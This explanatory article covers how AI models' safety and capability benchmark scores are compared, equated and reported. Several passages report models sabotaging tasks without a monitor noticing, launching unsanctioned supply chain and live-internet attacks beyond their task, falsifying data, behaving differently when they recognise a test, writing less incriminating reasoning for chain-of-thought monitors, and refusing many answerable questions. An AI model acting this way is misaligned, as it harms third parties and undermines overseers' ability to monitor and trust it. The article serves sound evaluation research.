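Capability can also raise a safety score. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and the computing power used to train them. Scores on many of these benchmarks correlated strongly with both. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A developer can do this by accident if its safety benchmark mostly rewards knowledge and reasoning.

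Later work found the same problem in only some benchmarks. One is BBQ, the bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found to track reasoning. But many of the safety benchmarks in their study were nearly uncorrelated with each other, so they can't all be measuring capability. If two benchmarks each had a correlation of 0.9 with capability, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.62.

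To adjust for capability, researchers can fit a line that predicts a model's safety score from its capability, then compare each model's actual score with the predicted one. Suppose model A scores 82 on a safety benchmark where the line predicts 80, and model B scores 72 where it predicts 65. A leads by 10 points, but B beats its prediction by 7 points and A by only 2. This suggests that B's developer achieved more on safety than capability alone would explain. It doesn't make B the safer choice for a user, because adjusting the scores doesn't change how either model behaves.

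Adjusting for capability can also remove a real safety benefit, such as when better reasoning helps a model notice that a request is harmful. The result depends on which models the researchers used to fit the line, and the difference that remains after the adjustment partly reflects chance and differences in testing conditions.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, used a simpler adjustment for SHADE-Arena, a test in which evaluators ask a model to do an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing the harmful one. Because the model is told to do the harmful task, the test measures the ability to sabotage rather than the inclination. Anthropic's Claude models succeeded at the harmful tasks much more often than OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues divided each model's success rate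 on the harmful tasks by its success rate on the ordinary ones, and concluded that most of the difference came from how well the models worked with Anthropic's test software. After the adjustment, OpenAI's o3 was less effective at sabotage than expected and its o4-mini more effective.

The test software discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have hurt OpenAI's reasoning models most. Dividing the two rates cancels this effect only if it lowers both by the same proportion. Hiding an action may depend more on earlier reasoning than the ordinary task does, in which case the ratio would still understate those models' ability to sabotage.

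### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

These results come from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and both included their own models for comparison. They accessed the models through APIs, and each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so that the tests could run. The results therefore apply to the models rather than to products such as the ChatGPT and Claude apps.

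In their halves of the exchange, OpenAI (2025) usually tested Claude with reasoning on, while Bowman and colleagues turned it off for their largest set of tests. This setting can raise or lower a model's safety results. In one OpenAI test, where the model had to act as a mathematics tutor without giving away the answer, the Claude models resisted persuasion better with reasoning off.

OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy show how refusals can make a model look safer. The questions were hard, and the models could not search the web. The two Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models refused far fewer and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. On SimpleQA, one of the tests, o3 and both Claude models had about the same ratio of correct to wrong answers.

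Suppose two models are each right half of the time when they answer. The first answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong, while the second answers 90 and gets 45 wrong. A table of wrong answers would make the first look three times as reliable, but it only answers less often. If a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, the first model is the better choice; if it does less, the second is. OpenAI counts a refusal as better than a wrong answer when a model is unsure. This is reasonable, but if a safety table leaves out refusals, readers can't see that the model with fewer errors also gave fewer correct answers.

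Both companies warned readers not to use the exchange as a ranking. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because each company had better access to its own models and knew them better. Bowman and colleagues gave the same reasons for focusing on broad impressions. They also had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because their software did not work with its interface.

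Even the broad impressions need careful reading. Bowman and colleagues describe o3 and o4-mini in their summary as aligned at least as well as Claude overall, but in their detailed results o4-mini did worse than Claude on many kinds of behaviour, including cooperation with harmful requests.

### Tests and judges made by a competitor

Developers often build safety tests from their own models' failures, since those are the failures they want to fix. This makes the tests harder for their own models than for others. Suppose models A and B each answer 10% of 1,000 prompts harmfully, and their failures are unrelated. A's developer collects the 100 prompts that A failed and runs both models on them. B will fail about 10. If A fails all 100 again, B will look ten times safer, although the two models are equally safe on the full set.

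Some of the tests in the exchange had this bias. OpenAI tested whether models would keep following a developer's instructions when a user pushed against them, using conversations that human testers had developed against particular OpenAI models. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than o3, and OpenAI said it expected this because of how the conversations were developed.

OpenAI also ran each model 100 times in 13 scenarios designed to tempt it into deceptive behaviour, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. It had developed almost all of the scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, which put its models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's models may therefore be less deceptive than the other company's, but nobody has measured how large the disadvantage was.

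The same bias favours the new model in comparisons with older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessors on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI produced these prompts by attacking past GPT models, and it notes that the older models' lower scores are therefore expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to create Astra's training data. This reduces the concern that Astra was trained on similar attacks, but all the prompts were still made to defeat earlier models.

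A competitor's automatic grader can introduce errors. When OpenAI ran a set of 60 prohibited requests in about 20 variations each, its grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the gap. The grader often marked an answer as harmful when the model had redirected the request to something harmless instead of refusing. In one case, a landlord asked for a polite way to turn away certain groups of tenants. Opus 4 explained how to screen tenants lawfully, and the grader counted this as a failure. The grader made such errors with every model, but more often with Claude.

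Bowman and colleagues used Claude Opus 4 as their judge and did not tell it which model it was grading. This prevents favouritism based on a model's name, but the judge could still give higher scores to answers that read like its own. It often scored o3 as well as or better than Claude. That result is more convincing because it goes against the testers' interest, and favouritism would have pushed the scores in Claude's favour.

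But other biases may have helped o3. Anthropic had built the test software for Claude, and o3 and GPT-4o made clear mistakes with its tools in about 6% of conversations. A model that fails to operate a tool can't do harm with it, so test software that is harder for a model to use can also make that model look safer. Bowman and colleagues doubt that this changed their results on misuse much. However, when they used a different Claude model to search for weaknesses in shorter conversations, o3 no longer did better than the Claude 4 models.

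### Safer model or safer product?

A model usually reaches users with extra instructions, filters and monitoring, and these can change a comparison as much as a new model can. OpenAI tested four models in simulated workplace software, where vague instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. It counted unintended outcomes, such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases. It then repeated the test with a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user for approval.

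| Model | Unintended outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra leads Sol by 15.4 points without the policy and by 5.0 with it. The gap without the policy is better evidence about the models, but the gap with it is closer to what customers get, because the policy is on by default. Comparing Sol with the policy to Terra without it would make Sol look safer, because its rate is lower, but Sol does worse than Terra both when the two models have the policy and when neither does.

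Another of OpenAI's comparisons may mix the effects of models and safeguards. In Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol. OpenAI says the tested version of Astra had safeguards enabled but does not say the same of Sol. If Sol was tested without safeguards, Astra's safeguards account for some of the 18.5-point gap.

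### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison that seems to contradict OpenAI's view that Astra is safer than Sol. AISI gave the models difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation and looked for supply chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

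AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra and switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity. Help Net Security does not report whether Sol's classifiers were also off. If they were on, they may have stopped some of Sol's attacks, which would explain part of the gap.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Astra and Sol. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits the two percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Even with that few runs, the gap would be about three standard errors.

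A difference in skill is a more serious alternative explanation, because the percentages count completed attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test, also with safeguards disabled, in which the models were assigned to take over a well-defended simulated network. Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and Sol always failed. Like model X, Sol could therefore have tried supply chain attacks more often than its 6.3% suggests and failed at most of them. Some evidence against this is that AISI also found that Astra engaged in attack activity, which includes steps short of a completed attack, more often than the earlier models. Astra was probably more inclined to attack in these simulations, but the ratio of 29.2 to 6.3 doesn't measure by how much.

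The wording of the task also affected the attack rate. OpenAI's system card, published before AISI's own account, reports attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Most of the attacks therefore depended on unclear instructions, although Astra did sometimes ignore clear ones. The 12.0% and the later 29.2% may come from different scenarios or different definitions of an attack. Comparing Sol's 6.3% with the 12.0% gives a twofold difference instead of a nearly fivefold one, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

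OpenAI ran a similar test and found the opposite order. It gave both models very hard hacking problems and planted a vulnerable system nearby that they had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Both tests measure whether a model goes beyond its task when tempted, but OpenAI's uses two planted services and AISI's uses outside software projects. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's zero is limited evidence about other situations. Neither test alone can therefore show which model respects limits better in general.

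AISI's result also can't show how often the released Astra attacks anyone, because customers use it with classifiers and monitoring meant to block such behaviour. The result is more relevant to people who run the model without those protections, including its developer, and to anyone who wants to know what could happen if the protections failed.

### Recognising a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Let w be the share of cases in which it does, t its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and u its rate in the others. Then

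measured rate = w × t + (1 − w) × u

Suppose two models never misbehave when they recognise a test, and otherwise misbehave 10% of the time. If one recognises half of the tests and the other recognises a tenth, their measured rates of misbehaviour will be 5% and 9%. The first looks much safer, but the two would behave the same outside tests.

Evaluators check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for signs that it recognises a test. OpenAI found remarks about being tested in the reasoning of both Opus 4 and o3 during the 2025 exchange. Such remarks have become common in some tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found them in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs and Sol in 36%. Apollo nevertheless considered Astra's low rates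 weak evidence about its alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had little time for testing. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it could not compare how often Astra and Sol recognised a test.

OpenAI made that comparison in another experiment. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had each model continue them with simulated tools. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra wrote about being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model wrote about being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks.

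The formula also implies that the recognition Astra put into words probably doesn't explain its lead. If Astra had behaved perfectly in the 9.6% of cases and the rest were typical, its true rate would be 1/(1 − 0.096) ≈ 1.11 times the measured one. This would raise 34 flags to about 38, still far below 73.

Recognition that it did not put into words could still matter. OpenAI also reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to write incriminating things in it. Because the monitor relied on the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour, some of the drop in flags could also come from less revealing reasoning rather than better conduct. A check based only on the models' actions would be less affected by this, but it would miss some kinds of deception.

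Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had concluded that its surroundings were simulated, the 29.2% figure would overstate the risk outside the simulation.

Models can mistake parts of a real environment for a simulation. OpenAI's system card notes that other developers' models did so in earlier security incidents, before they acted outside their task. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and Sol, with its classifiers disabled, took 2. These counts are not a fair basis for ranking the two models unless each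 had the same number of runs, but they show that such behaviour also occurs outside simulations.

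## Can incomplete score tables be combined into one fair ranking?

The release tables of two models may share few benchmarks or none, so ranking the models means combining scores from different tests. The simplest method is to average the scores each model has, but this favours models tested on easier benchmarks.

### When 50% is a better result than 84%

Suppose that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows the curve

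score = Φ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's latent ability, a single number inferred from its scores on benchmarks of different difficulty. The benchmark's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model would score 50%. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply scores rise with ability. Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, an S-shaped curve that goes from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at an input of 0.

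Let a = 1 for two benchmarks, an easy one with b = −1 and a hard one with b = 1. Model X scores 84% on the easy one. Since Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, X's ability must be about 0. Model Y scores 50% on the hard one, so its ability is 1. The curves also predict the scores that nobody has published:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average of published scores | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 84% (published) | 16% (predicted) | 84% | 50% |
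| Model Y | 98% (predicted) | 50% (published) | 50% | 74% |

Y is the better model on both benchmarks, but the average of the published scores puts it 34 points behind.

Some evaluators first convert each score into its distance from the benchmark's average. This doesn't make the ranking fair, because an average result among leading models then counts the same as an average result among weak ones.

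In the example, the two difficulties are known, but in practice researchers estimate them from models tested on both benchmarks. If a third model scores 84% on the easy benchmark and 16% on the hard one, the two difficulties must be 2 units apart, whatever that model's ability. Without any such overlap, X's 84% and Y's 50% would be consistent with either model being stronger. Putting different tests on one scale in this way is called score equating. It comes from educational testing, where students often take different exams.

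### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses score equating for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They use a logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape as Φ:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the observed ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about 19% of the table was filled. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those ranked, funded the work and employs two of the five authors.

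The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves all predictions the same, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. When they used other benchmarks as the anchor, the estimated capabilities changed very little.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. With all of them included, the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. That is precise enough for a rough trend but of little use for comparing close rivals, because the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four months of progress at the average rate.

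The index has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Overview* listed 41 benchmarks in June 2026. By September, its *Included benchmarks* listed 59, with ECI scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself. It takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and for the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU, from developers.

Outside scores depend partly on how each model was tested. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that different models on the same outside benchmark generally ran in different harnesses.

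Curve fitting corrects for harness effects only when they are the same for every model. If a poor harness lowers every model's score on a benchmark equally, the benchmark looks harder and the ranking is unaffected. If only one model has a better harness, the gain raises that model's estimated ability. Suppose the harness adds 10 points to one of the model's scores. If the model has 20 scores, its average rises by half a point, but if it has four, its average rises by 2.5 points. The ECI includes models with as few as four scores, so it is least reliable for models that few people have tested.

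Epoch AI also takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across reasoning levels and providers, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This favors models that evaluators have tried in more settings, for the same reason that entering several variants helped developers on Chatbot Arena.

Another difficulty is that few benchmarks are hard enough for the strongest models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that most benchmarks were below that model's level, which made its score less certain. Adding very hard new tests is of limited help, because when nearly every model scores close to zero, the data show only the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

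### Ten good benchmarks or all 148?

An evaluator with a sparse table could keep only a few well-chosen benchmarks or use them all. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) compares the two approaches. Its dataset, WildScores, contains developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations (a model at two reasoning levels counts as two) on 148 benchmarks. Only 10.3% of the possible scores are available. If those scores were spread at random, two configurations would share between one and two benchmarks on average.

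Lin and Lin held back groups of related benchmarks, estimated the models' abilities from the rest, and checked how well the resulting ranking matched the rankings on the held-back benchmarks. Among models with at least three scores on a curated set of ten benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.804 when they used only that set and 0.839 when they used everything. The gain of 0.035 is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.018 to 0.052).

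However, many of the scores came from mismatched tests. When Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks with unresolved differences in version or settings, the rankings improved. The table shows the correlations for one fixed group of models and held-back benchmarks:

| | Curated set | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Including the 38 doubtful benchmarks | 0.743 | 0.794 |
| Without them | 0.791 | 0.815 |

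Five of the ten curated benchmarks passed this check, and those five predicted the other rankings better than all ten had. They did about as well as the whole unfiltered collection, whose advantage shrank to 0.024 and was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests. The check also changed the mix of subjects, so better-matched conditions may not explain the whole improvement. Extra scores seem to help, but an evaluator with limited time might gain as much by checking the settings used for the scores already in the table.

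### Tests that count more than once

Using every benchmark is also a problem because some are nearly the same test. RULER, a test of how well models handle long texts, appears in WildScores as six benchmarks, one for each text length. A popular leaderboard for models that read images averages eight benchmarks, including MathVista and MMStar, but MMStar took 345 of its 1,500 questions from MathVista. Ho and colleagues note that their own method has the same weakness, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence.

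Lin and Lin reduce the weight of benchmarks that resemble each other. A language model turns a short description of each benchmark into a point in space, so that similar descriptions lie close together. The weight of benchmark i is then

weight(i) = 1 / Σ k(d(i,j)), with k(d) = e^(−d²/2h²)

The sum runs over all benchmarks j, including i itself. The similarity k is 1 for identical descriptions and close to 0 for distant ones. The parameter h sets how quickly k falls with the distance d. A benchmark that resembles no other has a weight of 1. Five identical benchmarks have a weight of 1/5 each, so together they count as one benchmark.

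A fair ranking method should ignore exact copies of a benchmark, since they contain no new information. To test this, Lin and Lin added four copies of one benchmark and ranked the 354 configurations again. They did this for eight benchmarks.

| Method | Average change in rank |
|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 5.9 places |
| Fitted curves, all benchmarks weighted equally | 1.95 places |
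| Fitted curves, similar benchmarks weighted less | 0.63 places |

Some configurations moved much further than the average, by up to 44 places even with the weighting.

Weighting can increase the average shift in rank when models report different tests. Suppose a benchmark has four copies, and each of the five versions gets a weight of 1/5. A model that reports all five gets a total weight of 1, while a model that reports only the original gets 1/5, even though its single score is just as informative. When only a quarter of the models that reported the original also reported the copies, the average shift was 0.76 places with the weighting and 0.68 without it.

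Overlap this small is common in real tables. Lin and Lin matched each of the 148 benchmarks with the one whose description was most similar. For 66 of them, at most a quarter of the models with a reported score on the benchmark also had one on its match.

The solution was to calculate the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has scores for. If a model has a score only on the original benchmark, that benchmark then gets full weight. With a quarter of the copies present, the average shift fell to 0.15 places, and the new rule beat equal weights in all 88 versions of the test that used fitted curves like these.

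The weighting does not make the ranking more accurate. The weighted ranking predicted the held-back benchmarks about as well as equal weighting did, and the small differences could be due to chance. Descriptions are also an imperfect guide to what tests measure. In a separate set of 143 tasks, models that did unexpectedly well or badly on one task were not clearly more likely to do the same on a task with a similar description than on other tasks. The weighting does protect a ranking against duplicated tests, which is useful if a developer or leaderboard might list several versions of the same test.

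### Withheld results bias the fitted ability

Curve fitting can still work when some scores are missing. If a developer skips an easy test because its model would score 98%, the estimate of the model's ability will be less precise but not biased, since the other scores imply a result of about 98%. The estimate will be biased if a developer leaves out a score because it was worse than the model's other results would suggest.

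Suppose two models take four benchmarks, all with a = 1 and b = 0. The first scores 50% on each, and the second scores 30%, 45%, 55% and 70%. Both average 50%, so both have a fitted ability of 0. If each developer withholds its model's two worst results, the first model still averages 50%, but the second averages 62.5% and its fitted ability rises to 0.32. The second model then ranks higher, even though both developers followed the same rule.

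The fit uses only published scores, so an unpublished bad result cannot lower the estimate. If all developers withheld bad results, the benchmarks would also look easier than they are, which would cancel part of the inflation that the models share but not the uneven model's extra advantage.

A rough calculation shows how large the bias could be. Ho and colleagues' fitted curves typically missed actual scores by about 10 percentage points. If these errors follow a normal distribution and a developer withholds every score below its model's curve, the remaining scores will average about 8 points too high. Few developers are likely to be that selective, but gaps between leading models are often smaller than 8 points.

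Lin and Lin measured the effect of selective reporting on the same 143 tasks, using nearly complete results from 30 older models. They kept a quarter of the scores, either at random or with high scores more likely to be kept. The ranking's correlation with held-back tasks was 0.17 with random omissions and 0.11 with selective ones. Both versions had the same number of scores, so the drop came from which scores were missing. Weighting similar tasks less made almost no difference. Because the correlations are all low and nobody knows how selective real developers are, the experiment does not measure the size of the bias in WildScores.

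The ECI is probably less exposed to this bias, because it takes only 14 of its 59 benchmarks from developers. Ho and colleagues also looked for signs of benchmark-specific training or selective reporting in their earlier data. They compared nine recent benchmarks reported by at least one large developer with ten reported by none. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or two to three months of progress at the average rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a difference almost as large, so this is weak evidence of a problem. The test also averages over all models, so it could miss an advantage that only one developer had.

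### The same model at 61 and at 53

A combined score also depends on the index version. Artificial Analysis combines a chosen set of benchmarks with fixed weights into its Intelligence Index. In the data that Lin and Lin downloaded on September 3, 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 at its highest reasoning setting and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Four days later, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 of the index and announced a score of 53 for both models.

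Astra lost about 8 points and Fable 5.1 nearly 13, so subtracting a fixed number would not convert old scores into new ones. Another model that scored 57 on version 4.3 would be 4 points ahead of Astra, but a reader who remembered Astra's old score of 61 would think it was 4 behind. This mistake is easy to make because the downloaded data do not include the version number. ECI values from June and September 2026 have a similar problem, since the number of benchmarks rose from 41 to 59 in between.

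Even within one version, the ranking depends on how the scores are combined. Lin and Lin applied their method to 14 benchmarks from the September 3 data and compared the resulting ranking with the Intelligence Index. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 across 603 configurations. But Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort ranked 10th with their method and 22nd on the index, while Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort ranked 17th with their method and 6th on the index. The two methods use different tests and weights, so neither ranking is clearly right.

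### Does one number hide too much?

In these methods, a model's predicted score on each benchmark rises with its ability. A model with a higher ECI is therefore expected to lead on every benchmark, and any exception counts as an error in the fit. Some of these errors differ between model families. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photo was taken. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. An index that gives a Gemini model a small overall lead could therefore mislead a buyer who needs a coding model.

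The main argument for a single number is that different benchmarks rank models fairly similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those in the same category. But much of this agreement may come from comparing strong models with weak ones, as it did on the Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a highly specialised model may also get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

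An alternative to a single ranking is to score models separately in each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but recalculates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for fields such as law and finance that weight each capability by how often real work in the field requires it. Field-specific scores are more useful to a buyer with a particular purpose, but each uses fewer tests, so chance and missing scores affect it more.

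### Equal gaps need not be equal gains

Equal gains in benchmark scores can correspond to very different gains in ability. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that model Y's ability rises from 1 to 1.5. Its expected score rises by 19 points on the hard benchmark, from 50% to 69%, but by less than 2 on the easy one, from 97.7% to 99.4%. Averaging the two gains would make the improvement look about half as large as on the hard benchmark, because the score on the easy one had almost no room to rise.

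Fitted abilities partly correct for this, but their spacing depends on the curve the researchers chose. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well. Stretching the ability scale and adjusting the curves to match leaves every predicted score unchanged. Abilities of 0, 1 and 2 could become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, which keeps the models in the same order but makes the second gap almost three times the first. The data alone therefore can't show that equal gaps on the index are equal improvements.

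Comparing the index with something measured in ordinary units makes the gaps easier to interpret. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts METR's time horizon fairly well, with the horizon doubling for roughly every 0.19 units. By this measure, a 0.2-unit gain from 2.45 adds about five times as much task time as the same gain from 2.0.

People's impressions of progress may not match the index either. In a version of the fit that included older models, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, yet many people found the second step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step feel smaller, or that sparse data made the estimates for the early models unreliable. A unit near the top of the scale may also make less difference to ordinary users than one near the bottom.

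## How should a comparison be designed, run and reported?

Evaluators have to prevent selective reporting and unequal harnesses themselves, mostly through decisions they make before any model runs, because an index cannot recover a score that a developer withheld and a fitted curve cannot remove an advantage that only one model's harness provided.

### Before the first run

The evaluator first writes down the claim to be tested, including the model versions, the kind of task, the conditions and how large a lead would matter. A company that needs a coding assistant might ask which of two models completes more long programming tasks for at most $10 per task, in the harness its staff already use. Writing this down takes almost no effort and makes it harder to present a narrow win as general superiority afterwards.

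A written rule then fixes which tests and rival models to include. It could include the current version of every coding benchmark that at least two developers have reported in the past six months, and the strongest model that each large developer sells to the public on a stated date. A buyer with a limited budget would add a price limit. The date matters because several rivals may appear at once. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made major model announcements in the same week of September. If a table states its cut-off date, readers can see why a new rival is missing.

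The rule stops evaluators from picking favourable tests and rivals after seeing the scores. In the earlier example of two equal models and 12 independent benchmarks, naming five benchmarks in advance cut the chance of reporting wins on all five from 81% to 3%. The evaluator should publish the rule or leave it with an outsider before the scores exist, so that readers can confirm it came first.

A rule for choosing tests, written in advance, may let in a test that turns out to be broken. The evaluator can still drop that test, but should give the reason and report the score anyway. Developers usually follow benchmark scores throughout training, so they may already know how their model will do when they write the rule. An advance commitment is therefore more convincing when it comes from an outside evaluator or when the tests are newer than the model.

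### During the runs

All models should answer the same items, since otherwise one may get an easier set. Evaluators can drop faulty items if the reason has nothing to do with how the compared models performed. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild 200 programs from their compiled versions. Anthropic left out 34 of them because the original program itself scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests, and compared its three models on the other 166. These scores should not be compared with a rival's score on all 200.

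Each model should run in a common harness and also in the best harness available for it. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard, which tests how well models understand existing code, has results of both kinds for two models. Codex and Claude Code are their developers' own harnesses, and mini-SWE-agent is a simple common one. GPT-5.4's lead over Opus 4.6, in points, depends on the combination:

| | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (33.3) | Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent (30.0) |
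|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex (40.8) | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent (36.3) | 3.0 | 6.3 |

The lead is 7.5 points when each model uses its developer's harness and 6.3 when the models share one, so the two fair comparisons give similar results. Mismatched comparisons give leads from 3.0 to 10.8 points. Testing both ways doubles the number of runs, and the evaluator has to spend similar effort tuning each model's best harness.

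To make budgets comparable, an evaluator can give every model the same limit on tokens, time or money, or run each model at several effort levels and plot score against cost. Setting every model to maximum effort is simpler but can favour some models over others. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort on FrontierCode, a benchmark that penalises changes outside the task, because it made more small, unrequested edits at higher levels.

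A buyer may also choose a different model from a plot of score against cost than from a table of top scores. On CursorBench, run by the coding company Cursor, Fable 5.1 at medium effort scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort (68.0% and 67.2%) but cost much less per task ($3.53 and $5.69).

Effort labels don't mean the same thing for every developer. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard defines low, medium and high effort as 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 reasoning tokens for reasoning models from developers other than OpenAI. Those models' settings therefore match, but OpenAI's may differ.

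Finally, the evaluator should keep the prompt, answer and score for every item. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes doing this and linking each run to the exact version of its code. Such records let outsiders find out why two scores differ. For example, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch AI suspects different settings but says that evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature, which makes the cause hard to establish.

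Publishing full records can leak test items into training data. Epoch AI blocks automated visitors from its records, and for FrontierMath it shows only the records for ten public questions. A list of which numbered items each model passed would reveal much less and still allow a paired analysis.

### After the runs

If the evaluator has kept the item-level results, a paired analysis gives the lead a margin of error at no extra cost.

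The evaluator should then remove one test at a time and recalculate the overall lead. With six tests, this gives six new leads, and the smallest and largest show how much the result depends on any one test. The evaluator can check claims about rank the same way, by removing one rival at a time. These checks need no new runs, but they only show the influence of tests and rivals already in the table.

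The report should also list every missing, failed and discarded run. Otherwise, an evaluator could repeat a disappointing run until the score improved. The list should include refusals too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the model's safeguards refused some requests from outside evaluators. The evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Either choice is defensible, but the second measures a combination of two models.

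The whole procedure is expensive for long tasks. DeepSWE v1.1 has 113 long software engineering tasks, and its public leaderboard uses four runs per model. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) reproduces the June leaderboard, which lists an average cost of $21.63 a task for Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort, so four full runs would cost about $9,800. A second harness would roughly double this, and further effort levels would add more. An evaluator who can't afford everything should probably use fewer benchmarks before giving up matching conditions, because ten mismatched scores can all be wrong in the same direction.

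### Using scores that others have published

A reader with only published scores can still state a claim, set a rule for choosing tests and rival models, and remove one test at a time to see whether the result changes. The reader can also check whether two tables report the same scores for a model that appears in both. If the scores differ, the model was probably tested under different conditions.

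AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, shows how useful this is:

| | Meta's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 49.6 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 41.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7 | 18.1 |

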